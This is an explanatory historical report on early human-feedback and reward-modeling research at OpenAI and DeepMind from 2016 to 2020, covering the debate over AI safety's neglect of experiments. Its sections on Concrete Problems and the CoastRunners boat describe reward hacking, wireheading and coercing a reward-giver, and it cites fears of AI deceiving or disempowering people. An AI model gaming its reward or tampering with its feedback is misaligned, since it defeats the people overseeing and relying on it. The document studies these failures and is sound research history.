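# Human feedback and reward modeling research by safety-motivated researchers, 2016–2020

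## The charge of neglect and the ideas needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does, instead of on a scoring rule written by a programmer. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers at the laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind did much of the early work of this kind with neural networks, first in video games and simulated robots and then with programs that write text. The name RLHF became common only later. Several of these researchers took up the subject because they feared what far more capable AI might do. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, explains to general readers the fear that advanced systems may develop dangerous goals that lead them to deceive or disempower people. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data,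 makes that outcome harder to avoid. Alignment is the attempt to make such systems do what people intend.

This research is part of a dispute about the history of AI safety. Critics say the field spent its early years reasoning about hypothetical machines and ignored, or nearly ignored, experiments on real ones. This report calls that claim the charge of neglect. Defenders usually reply with a short list of names, most of them from the two laboratories.

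Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes DeepMind as an early home for people who wanted to work on alignment with more money and research time than a university could give them. OpenAI began in San Francisco at the end of 2015 as a nonprofit. Its main figures in this research were Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who came from theoretical computer science and led much of the alignment work. At DeepMind they were Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna and Legg. The two groups wrote papers together, and some researchers moved between them. Irving went to DeepMind in 2019, and Leike later left DeepMind for OpenAI.

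### Reward, policy and reward model

In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The policy is the part that chooses: given a situation *s*, it assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to each possible action *a*. For a game-playing program the actions are joystick moves, and for a language model they are the next pieces of text. Training adjusts the policy's internal weights, θ, so that the total reward over many attempts goes up. A common family of methods makes each adjustment in proportion to

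α · A(*s*, *a*) · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable, α is a step size, and A, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. Actions that did better than expected become more likely, and actions that did worse become less likely.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Alex Turner (2024) points out that the reward in these methods only controls how strongly training changes the network. The formula does not imply that the finished system will want reward, or even represent it. Readers of the post objected that some designs do aim at reward directly. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through possible continuations and picks moves by their expected score. Both points are right about the systems they describe. The difference matters because much early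 writing on AI risk assumed that reinforcement learners inherently seek reward.

Before this period, supplying a reward usually meant writing a rule. Suppose an engineer gives a warehouse robot one point for each package it scans. The engineer wants a sorted warehouse, but a robot that scans the same box all day will outscore one that sorts. The rule matches the engineer's goal in the cases the engineer thought of, but training also explores behavior nobody thought of and strengthens whatever scores well. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. Stronger learners make the problem worse because they find more of the cases where the rule and the goal differ. For many tasks, nobody can write a rule at all, because people can recognize a graceful movement or a fair summary but cannot turn that recognition into code.

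A reward model is an attempt to avoid both problems. People judge samples of behavior, most often by saying which of two they prefer. A second neural network learns to give each sample a score that fits those choices. In the standard formula, if one sample scores *d* points higher than another, the model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores therefore give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Once the network predicts human choices fairly well, its score replaces the hand-written reward in training the policy. Researchers can keep collecting judgments as the policy learns new behaviors.

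The score is only an estimate of what people want. The reward model is trained on a limited number of judgments, and people misjudge, particularly when the work is hard to check. Training a policy too hard against the model can raise the score while people's actual ratings fall, which is known as overoptimization. So the warehouse robot's problem remains, but it now takes the form of a gap between the score and people's ratings, which researchers can at least measure. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders is about whether this amounts to progress on the dangers of advanced AI.

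### Agent foundations and prosaic alignment

The older tradition in the field worked differently. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, places the start of formal work in the 2000s, when writers moved from speculation to the tools of decision theory and Bayesian probability. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, grew out of this work. Its best-known home is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Typical questions are how a reasoner should trust its own future conclusions, and how two programs that can read each other's code could cooperate because each can prove that the other will. Researchers define an agent precisely and prove theorems about it, which doesn't require training a model.

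The strategy behind this is both defended and questioned in the discussion under *What just happened*, a retrospective on the field by former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo. The defense is that MIRI's plan put understanding first, and that solving agent foundations would have been far better than throwing computing power at systems nobody understood. An early contributor to the mathematics, however, sees little connection to the AI that companies are now building and calls the subject "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

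Prosaic alignment is Christiano's term for the opposite approach, which is to work out how to align very capable AI on the assumption that people will build it with known methods, such as deep learning, and without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. If the methods are known, researchers can begin testing answers on today's systems. But prosaic work isn't always empirical. Empirical machine learning means training or testing actual systems and reporting what they do, and much of prosaic alignment has consisted of proposals on paper. The charge of neglect will seem weaker than it is if everything written about deep learning is counted as an experiment, and stronger than it is if MIRI is taken for the whole field.

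### What the critics said

The bluntest version of the charge came in 2022, from a reader responding to Cotra. That July, her *Without specific countermeasures* argued that training powerful systems on human feedback in the most straightforward way would probably lead to an AI takeover. She granted that it was hard to name simple near-term experiments that would change her beliefs much, because the models of the day were not capable enough to behave in the way she feared. The exasperated reader wrote that machine learning relies on experimental results, while AI safety is "dominated so totally by theory that its own practitioners deny" that they can learn much from experiments before it is too late to matter. This complaint describes the field in 2022 and applies to 2016–2020 only by implication. It also treats one paragraph by one author as typical of everyone, and Cotra herself replied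 that most of the remaining technical work was empirical.

A milder argument from the same year drew on the history of science. Fields without steady measurements tend to settle into schools of thought around their founders, and working devices often come long before the theory that explains them, as steam engines came before thermodynamics. On this view, alignment was a young field at risk of settling into such schools. This warning about the field's direction is consistent with machine learning already supplying some evidence, and it is of little help in establishing who had run which experiments by 2020.

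By 2023 some critics were making a narrower version of the charge. They accepted that people worked with real models and that human feedback was good enough for current ones. But they said that many alignment researchers did theory with little connection to actual systems, while most of the others refined techniques that would predictably fail once AI became too capable for people to supervise. Like the earlier version, this charge was about the field at the time it was made.

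Turner's post criticizes older work, saying that the field is "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas". His main example is *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning tends to produce systems that seize control of their own reward signal, and that it therefore looked unpromising as a way to give AI good goals. Turner calls this nonsense and observes that reinforcement learning from human feedback became one of the best tools for doing so. He says he spent thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking on what he now considers a mistaken premise. He criticizes texts and arguments, but does not suggest that no one was running experiments. He welcomes a "healthy injection of empiricism" in recent years, which leaves open how much experimental work there was before.

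People were still making the complaint in April 2025, when a commenter called Yarrow wrote, under sammyboiz's *Alignment is not that hard* (2025), that most thinking about alignment took shape either before deep learning became popular, around 2012, or before the people doing the thinking "started really caring about deep learning". Yarrow proposed starting over. Yarrow also recalled Yudkowsky saying, around 2017, that deep learning would not lead to human-level AI, but reread the old messages in January 2026, found the memory unreliable and struck the passage out. The general claim does not depend on the anecdote, but the correction is a reason to rely on dated papers rather than recollections. Clara Collier makes a related complaint about MIRI in *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She writes that AI changed completely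 after 2008, "yet nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". MIRI's defenders answer that the story never depended on which kind of AI came first. Collier's criticism concerns only MIRI's argument, so the work done at OpenAI or DeepMind has no bearing on it.

People inside the field have made similar but gentler criticisms. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Ngo praised the AI safety movement for its attention to technical problems but added that its enthusiasm was typically "more about decision theory or agent foundations than ML itself". For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews published by the research organization FAR.AI, interviewees were asked about the movement's mistakes, and overreliance on overly theoretical argument was among the most common answers. There was no consensus among them, and a movement can rely too much on theory and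 still do a fair amount of experimental work.

Machine learning researchers also contributed to the distance between their field and safety research. *Diary of a Doomer*, a deep learning researcher's memoir, describes how colleagues in Montreal treated talk of extinction risk as crazy in the years after 2013. The mockery gave way to polite indifference only around 2016, with a widely read paper on safety problems and a first workshop at a major machine learning conference. Before then, a student who wanted to run safety experiments would have had trouble finding a supervisor who took the motive seriously.

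### Three versions of the charge

These statements run together at least three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The absolute version of the charge is that the early field did no empirical work at all. Few critics would defend it if pressed, though some of their wording comes close. It is also the easiest version to test, because a single paper from the period would refute it, provided the paper reported what a real learning system did and was written by researchers who worked on the problem because of the risk.

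For the last condition, a safety-motivated researcher is someone who said in papers, posts or interviews that risk from advanced AI was a main reason for the work. A paper's topic is not enough to establish this, because engineers had trained machines on human ratings before 2016 for ordinary reasons. An employer is not enough either, because most people at both laboratories were trying to build better AI. The memoir's author clearly meets the definition, having entered deep learning in 2013 largely out of worry about extinction, and believes that only one other person had entered the field earlier for that reason. If that is roughly right, there were very few such people when the period began. Stated motives are imperfect evidence, because some people may say what funders or recruits like to hear and others may keep quiet for fear of ridicule. Even a sincere motive does not guarantee that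 the work helped.

The marginal version is that some experiments took place but made up a negligible part of the field. Judging it requires counting researchers, publications and money, since a single paper can't settle the matter. The result depends on how the field is defined. A dozen people would be a negligible share of machine learning but a sizable share of a field that employed perhaps a few dozen. It also matters whether "the field" means the online community around MIRI or everyone who was paid to work on risks from advanced AI, including in industrial laboratories. Evidence for this version would be that a handful of people ran all the experiments while most researchers and funds went to theory. Evidence against it would be an experimental share that was large or grew quickly within the period.

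The irrelevance version of the charge accepts the experimental results but denies that they addressed the real problem. Some participants in the 2022 discussion went further and held that empirical alignment research had mainly produced more capable AI. The evidence on this version is the hardest to weigh, because people who agree about every result may still disagree about what the problem is. *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, a 2018 essay, examines the link between small artificial test scenarios and long-term concerns about powerful systems, on which much of the technical work relied. Turner gives a reason to distrust that link in one important case, where two behaviors share a name but not necessarily a cause. When a simple agent games its score, training has directly reinforced the bad behavior, whereas the feared future system would pursue its reward signal on its own initiative.

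The irrelevance version gains support if a company with no interest in safety would have run the same experiments at the same time to improve its products, or if the methods work only where people can already judge the results themselves. It loses support if the experiments showed real systems failing in ways theorists had predicted, or if they tested ways of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided.

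## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and the boat-race agent, 2016

In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems that they thought machine learning researchers could start testing at once. They reviewed earlier work on these problems and proposed experiments on each. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford University, and Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley, though Christiano did some of his work on the paper at OpenAI. No one from DeepMind was an author, but DeepMind's Shane Legg commented on the paper in detail. By August, Amodei had moved to OpenAI.

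*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design. Its authors supported work on privacy, fairness and deliberate misuse but left those subjects to others. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. A designer may choose the wrong objective (the quantity that training increases), which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, a problem called scalable oversight, or "scalable supervision" in the paper's abstract. Or the objective may be fine but the learning process may cause harm, through unsafe exploration or through a change in conditions after training, known as distributional shift.

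### Five problems and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Suppose the robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so training will favor knocking it over if that saves a second. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but can't list everything in an office that the robot might damage.

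"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explained why simple versions of a general penalty on changing the world fail. If the penalty grows with the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of a room and its starting state, a robot has a reason to stop other people from changing the room too. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing works better, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Simply penalizing influence as information theory measures it also fails. A button that cuts power to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. The paper suggested an experiment in a toy world where an agent moves a block past a set of vases. Rearranging the vases in every episode would prevent memorization, and researchers could see whether a penalized agent learned to avoid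 obstacles that nobody had told it about.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used the same office to illustrate reward hacking. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make more messes. The amount of bleach used may track cleaning well until the designer rewards the robot for each liter, after which it earns the most by pouring bleach down the drain. The paper also warned about rewards computed by a neural network, since a strong learner may find unusual inputs to which the network gives absurdly high scores. That warning applies directly to reward models. In the extreme case, called wireheading, a system tampers with whatever records its reward, and if a person supplies the reward, the system has an incentive to coerce that person. Earlier theorists had described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent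 distort its own perceptions so that it appears to score well. The paper proposed building richer simulations where such opportunities arise naturally, for instance by bending the light near a camera, and looking for learning methods that still pursue the real goal.

Scalable oversight is difficult because the best measure of an agent's work can take too long to apply to every training example. For the robot, that measure might be how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Training therefore has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. The authors proposed studying semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but researchers judge its performance on all of them. One approach is to train a model to predict the missing rewards. Such a model is close to the reward model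 of later work, and the authors cited a 2014 study that had already tried a version with direct human feedback.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed the experiments in order of difficulty. Researchers could start with balancing a pole on a cart, showing the agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes and checking whether it learned nearly as fast as when it saw the reward in every episode. Atari games would come next, with the agent asking for its score at well-chosen moments, such as when an enemy ship blows up. After that, a person could supply the rewards for a task like robot walking. The paper added that success would probably be useful for reinforcement learning regardless of its relevance to safety, which conceded part of the later charge that such work was irrelevant to safety.

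A cleaning robot that learns by trial and error should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can program around known dangers, for example by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but this works only when the list of dangers is short and complete. This problem, called safe exploration, already had a sizable literature. Some researchers used risk-sensitive methods, which optimized for the worst case instead of the average, and others let a learner experiment freely only where it could recover from any mistake. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* noted that nobody had yet tested the risk-sensitive methods with deep networks. It called for a collection of toy environments with many kinds of traps, regular enough that a careful agent could predict them.

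Distributional shift occurs when the robot moves from the factory floor where it trained to an office, where it uses chemicals that are too harsh or washes somebody's pet with soap. Such mistakes do the most damage when the system remains confident. Some of the authors had seen this in speech recognizers that trained on clean recordings and then gave confident wrong answers on noisy ones. A standard correction gives each training example *x* the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀ is how common that input was in training and *p*\* is how common it is in use. The correction assumes that the right answer for a given input has stayed the same, which designers can't test, and it becomes very unstable when the two settings differ a lot. The paper proposed building a state-of-the-art speech recognizer whose stated confidence would match its accuracy on noisy and accented speech, without performing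 worse on the original data.

### An agenda for two audiences

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains no experiments of its own, so it can't refute even the absolute version of the charge. Amodei called it "more kind of an agenda paper" in an August interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, and said he and his colleagues intended to follow it with papers on real systems. The paper supports the critics in one respect, because Amodei and colleagues made the complaint about neglect themselves in 2016, while trying to address it. They wrote that MIRI had studied advanced AI "at a more philosophical level" and had not focused much on modern machine learning, and that work on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical.

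*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can produce speculation without precision. The authors still expected the same problems to matter more as AI became more capable. Olah (2016), announcing the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the five problems "minor issues today" that would be important for future systems.

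Amodei was more direct with Conn. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, and he said that some of Bostrom's scenarios would arise from the paper's problems occurring in a system more powerful than humans. His disagreement with the long-term community was about tactics. He wanted to test a suspected problem, see which part of it was real and try again. But he also gave everyday reasons for his interest, such as the Google photo software that had labeled people of color as gorillas. The paper's text alone would not show that its authors were safety-motivated in the strict sense. The evidence is better for Christiano, since *What just happened* dates his significant alignment research to 2013 or earlier.

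Safety researchers liked the paper. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone and praised its empirical focus. MIRI, whose approach the authors had contrasted with their own, called the agenda "very promising" in its newsletter. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, was "very excited" and recommended the paper as a guide to the research his organization most wanted to fund. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors.

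Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) that many in machine learning had wondered how much safety research was possible. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had criticized talk of AI dangers as too vague for scientists to engage with. He told MIT Technology Review that the paper came from "the right people asking the right questions", though he was unsure whether the experiments would prove useful in practice. Amodei said he had met nobody who thought the problems should be left alone, only colleagues who preferred to leave them to someone else. He also thought that too few people had been working on such questions a year earlier, and that more were now asking to join. Etzioni's comment is stronger evidence of the paper's reception than Amodei's impressions, since Amodei co-wrote it.

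Ten years later, some of the people the paper influenced view it more critically. In *What just happened*, Ngo describes it as an early step toward a "more pragmatic and empirical approach" and argues that this approach ended up helping companies build more powerful AI under the banner of safety. This criticism is of what the field did with the agenda. The pole-balancing and vase experiments would hardly have helped anyone build a more powerful system.

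### The boat in the lagoon

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Amodei reported a result from a real learning system in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. The agent had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

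The agent trained on the score and learned to ignore the race. It steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

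DeepMind (2020) later explained the case in terms of reward shaping, which means rewarding a learner for intermediate steps to make a distant goal easier to learn. "Potential-based" shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state *s* a value Φ(*s*), such as distance along the course, and gives a reward of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for a move from *s* to *s*′, where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. Leaving the discount aside, a boat that circles back to its starting point loses on the way back exactly what it gained on the way out, so circling earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets gave a reward again on every lap, so circling was the better policy under that reward, and the learning algorithm had worked as it should.

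The episode shows that reward hacking can arise in ordinary practice. Nobody designed the game to provoke it, and the researchers who set up the benchmark did not foresee it, although Amodei had led a paper on the subject six months earlier. The episode is also weak evidence against the absolute version of the charge. It is weak because it comes from a short post about an accident in a benchmark for measuring ability, not from a planned safety experiment.

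The boat-race example doesn't show how often such failures happen, because Clark and Amodei described one striking game and did not report how many others in the benchmark had scores that matched the goal of the game. They also didn't compare weaker and stronger learners, so the example doesn't support the claim that the problem grows with capability. It also isn't evidence against Turner's point that training a system on a reward need not make the system want that reward.

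*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper that cites the boat, partly addresses the question of generality by examining when a substitute reward can rise while the true one falls. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, this can happen with any two rewards unless they rank the policies in the same order or one of them is constant. A conflict between score and goal is therefore possible almost everywhere. But the theorem doesn't establish whether a given training run will end up in one, so cases like the boat are still needed to study that.

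Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies without testing them. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. It could learn a "common sense" reward from many similar games. Or people could rate its behavior, and the two thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. They also saw that an agent that had learned from racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty might apply that lesson where leaving the road matters more, and that a neural network that computes rewards would be vulnerable to the odd inputs that the June paper had warned about.

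### Which problems received experiments

In June 2016, OpenAI noted that some of the five problems were already appearing in Gym, its collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. For side effects, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* points to SafeLife, a test set in a grid world that runs on the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Reward hacking became one of the categories in DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, where the leading algorithms at the time did very poorly. OpenAI took up safe exploration with Safety Gym, in which agents navigate around hazards in three dimensions. Distributional shift is the hardest to trace, because researchers with no particular interest in advanced AI were already working on it, and the same history highlights no safety experiment devoted to it. Scalable oversight moved fastest. The reading list for 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei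 on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (July 2017) included both the agenda and a new paper by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, among them Christiano and Amodei, on training agents from people's comparisons of short video clips.

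## Learning from comparisons of short video clips, 2017

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed, among other experiments, having a person supply the rewards for a task like robot walking. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues reported doing this for eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on the project at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The agents learned what to do from these choices, without ever receiving the score.

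The main obstacle was the amount of human time required. A reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can watch and rate. Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought that training on such time-consuming judgments was impractical. A reward model reduces the time needed because, once trained, it can score every moment of the agent's play without a person having to rate it.

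When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he first considered using only simulated feedback, in which a program chooses between clips according to a known rule. That would have been enough to show that an agent can learn from a practical number of comparisons. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. The study still included simulated raters for comparison. Using human feedback also affected what the project found, because some of its most useful results, good and bad, came from people judging differently than a program would.

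### From a choice to a reward

The system runs three processes at once, and none waits for the others. The first uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train the agent to get high scores from the reward model. The second takes pairs of clips from the agent's play and sends them to a person, who marks one as better, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The third trains the reward model on the answers collected so far, and the updated model then scores the agent. Because new clips keep coming from the agent's current play, the person can judge new behavior as the agent picks it up.

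The reward model gives a score r̂(*o*, *a*) to each moment, where *o* is what the agent observes and *a* is what it does. To predict a choice between two clips, Christiano and colleagues added up the scores of all the moments in each clip. If the totals are S₁ and S₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P₁ = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

This is the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) from the opening section, with *d* = S₁ − S₂. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

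Training adjusts the network to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

loss = −(μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂),

where P₂ is 1 − P₁ and the two μ values record the person's answer. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. A tie makes both of them ½, and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell". The loss is small when the network gave a high probability to the choice the person actually made, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

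As an invented example, suppose two clips of Pong last 25 steps each. The agent wins a point in clip 1 and only returns the ball in clip 2. A partly trained reward model gives clip 1 an average score of 0.06 per step and clip 2 an average of 0.02, so the totals are 1.5 and 0.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, P₁ is 4.48/6.13, or about 0.73. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training raises the scores in clip 1 a little and lowers those in clip 2. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as hard. A tie gives a loss of about 0.81 and pulls the two totals together.

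People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, and the formula makes such mistakes too unlikely. When the totals are 10 points apart, it puts the chance of a wrong answer at about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake produces a loss of 10 and a large adjustment in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which replaces P₁ with 0.9 × P₁ + 0.05. In the Pong example, this only lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71. When the totals are 10 points apart, the loss from a mistake falls to about 3, and the network barely adjusts to it.

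A person judges each clip as a whole, so the network can't learn from a single answer which moment led to the preference. It learns this over many comparisons. If people keep preferring clips in which the ball gets past the opponent, whatever else happens in them, the network gives those moments higher scores. Only differences between total scores affect the predictions, so adding the same amount to every moment of two equally long clips leaves the prediction unchanged. For this reason the team rescaled the scores to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the agent trained on them.

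In practice the team trained three reward models and averaged their rescaled scores. Each model learned from its own random resampling of the comparisons, with about 37% of the data held out to check that it was not just memorizing answers. The team also used the three models to choose which pairs to show the person. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most. A pair was a good candidate if the predicted chances that clip 1 would win were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If all three were about 0.9, the person's answer would probably add little information. The team called this method a crude approximation, since the ideal one would estimate how useful each answer would be.

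Raters were asked for comparisons most often at the start of training. For the Atari games, people or simulated raters first compared 500 pairs of clips from an agent that moved at random. The rate of requests then fell, to about half after five million frames of training. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that the many old judgments about clumsy play would not outweigh the new ones.

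### Robots and Atari games without a score

To measure success, the team chose tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the agent. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn something about the goal from the ending, so the team removed such endings. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens, because a reward model could have learned to read it.

Contractors gave most of the human feedback. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it, and were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the better clip was the one where its center moved further right, with height as the tiebreaker. Instructions like these nearly describe the hidden reward, so the benchmark tests show whether people can communicate a goal that somebody has already written down, and are less informative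 about goals that nobody knows how to write down.

On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, although training was less stable. Simulated raters, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, served as a benchmark for the human answers. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on Ant, a robot with several legs, where they were more useful. This was apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful for learning.

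The comparison between human and simulated raters is rough. The team ran each robotics task once with human feedback but averaged five runs for everything else, so small differences could easily be due to chance. For two of the eight tasks, an author supplied the answers because time was short.

With 1,400 simulated answers, agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model gives credit to behavior that usually comes before a reward, which makes the goal easier to learn. An anonymous reviewer, whose report was published by NIPS (now NeurIPS), a major machine learning conference, was not convinced and argued that simulated answers contain only part of the information in the true reward and so should do strictly worse. In the conference version, Christiano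 and colleagues mentioned two more possible causes, the relative scale of the rewards and a setting that encourages exploration. They did not report an experiment to separate these explanations, so the result is weak evidence that learned rewards are better than written ones.

The Atari games were harder, and the team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each. With simulated answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 comparisons. On Seaquest and Qbert they approached its performance more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved substantially but never matched it. Human answers generally worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as simulated answers with 40% fewer comparisons. The team suspected that human answers were less effective because of mistakes, disagreements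 between contractors working on the same run, and uneven working hours, which could concentrate the answers on a narrow part of the agent's play.

Human feedback helped most in Enduro, a driving game about overtaking other cars. An agent that moves at random almost never overtakes anyone, so it rarely learns that overtaking earns points. Contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, and agents trained on their answers beat the same learning algorithm trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter than the paper and wrote that in a couple of games, "like Qbert and Breakout", the system failed to work at all.

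Christiano and colleagues gave two figures for the share of the agent's experience that people had to judge. The abstracts of the preprint and the conference paper say less than 1%, while the abstract on the conference's website says about 0.1%. Leike and colleagues had already given the smaller figure in June, so it can't be the result of later improvements, and the set-up described in the paper does not readily produce it. For an Atari game, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps out of 50 million steps of training, or 0.55%. The game produces four frames for every step, so the smaller figure may have come from dividing 275,000 by all 200 million frames, which gives 0.14%. In their conclusion the team reported a reduction of "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", which agrees with 0.1%, but they did not show the calculation. "Less than 1%" is the safer figure for the Atari games.

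Human time now cost only somewhat more than computing. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing to train the agent cost about $25. Free labels would have cut the total by only about 60%.

### A backflip and other new goals

The team used the benchmark tasks only to check that the method worked. The method is meant for goals that have no reward function, so they also tried three of those. From 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned from 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars, although changes in the background confused it.

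According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. The 900 pairs of clips, at about 1.5 seconds a clip, add up to 45 minutes of video, or roughly 1% of that experience. For comparison, OpenAI spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. The formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended partly on height. It produced a much less elegant flip than the one learned from human feedback.

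These goals had no score, so the only evidence that the agents reached them is video. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and knew how the system worked, and their comparison with the hand-written reward depends on their own taste. Still, a backflip is easy to recognize, so viewers can tell from the videos whether the robot does one. The backflip is better evidence for the central idea than any of the benchmark scores, because people conveyed a goal they could recognize but found awkward to put into code.

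### Failures in Pong and in a grasping task

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time, using simulated answers. Choosing questions by disagreement between the reward models gave worse results on some tasks than choosing them at random.

On the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on single frames would have needed many more comparisons to do as well as one trained on clips. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, their judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team aimed for the shortest clips past that point.

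They also compared learning from choices between clips with learning from scores, where a simulated rater gave each clip's true total reward. Choices worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. Neither method was consistently better on Atari, where the team had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign. The team used comparisons mainly because people are more consistent when choosing between clips than when scoring them, but this experiment could not test that reason because simulated raters are perfectly consistent at both.

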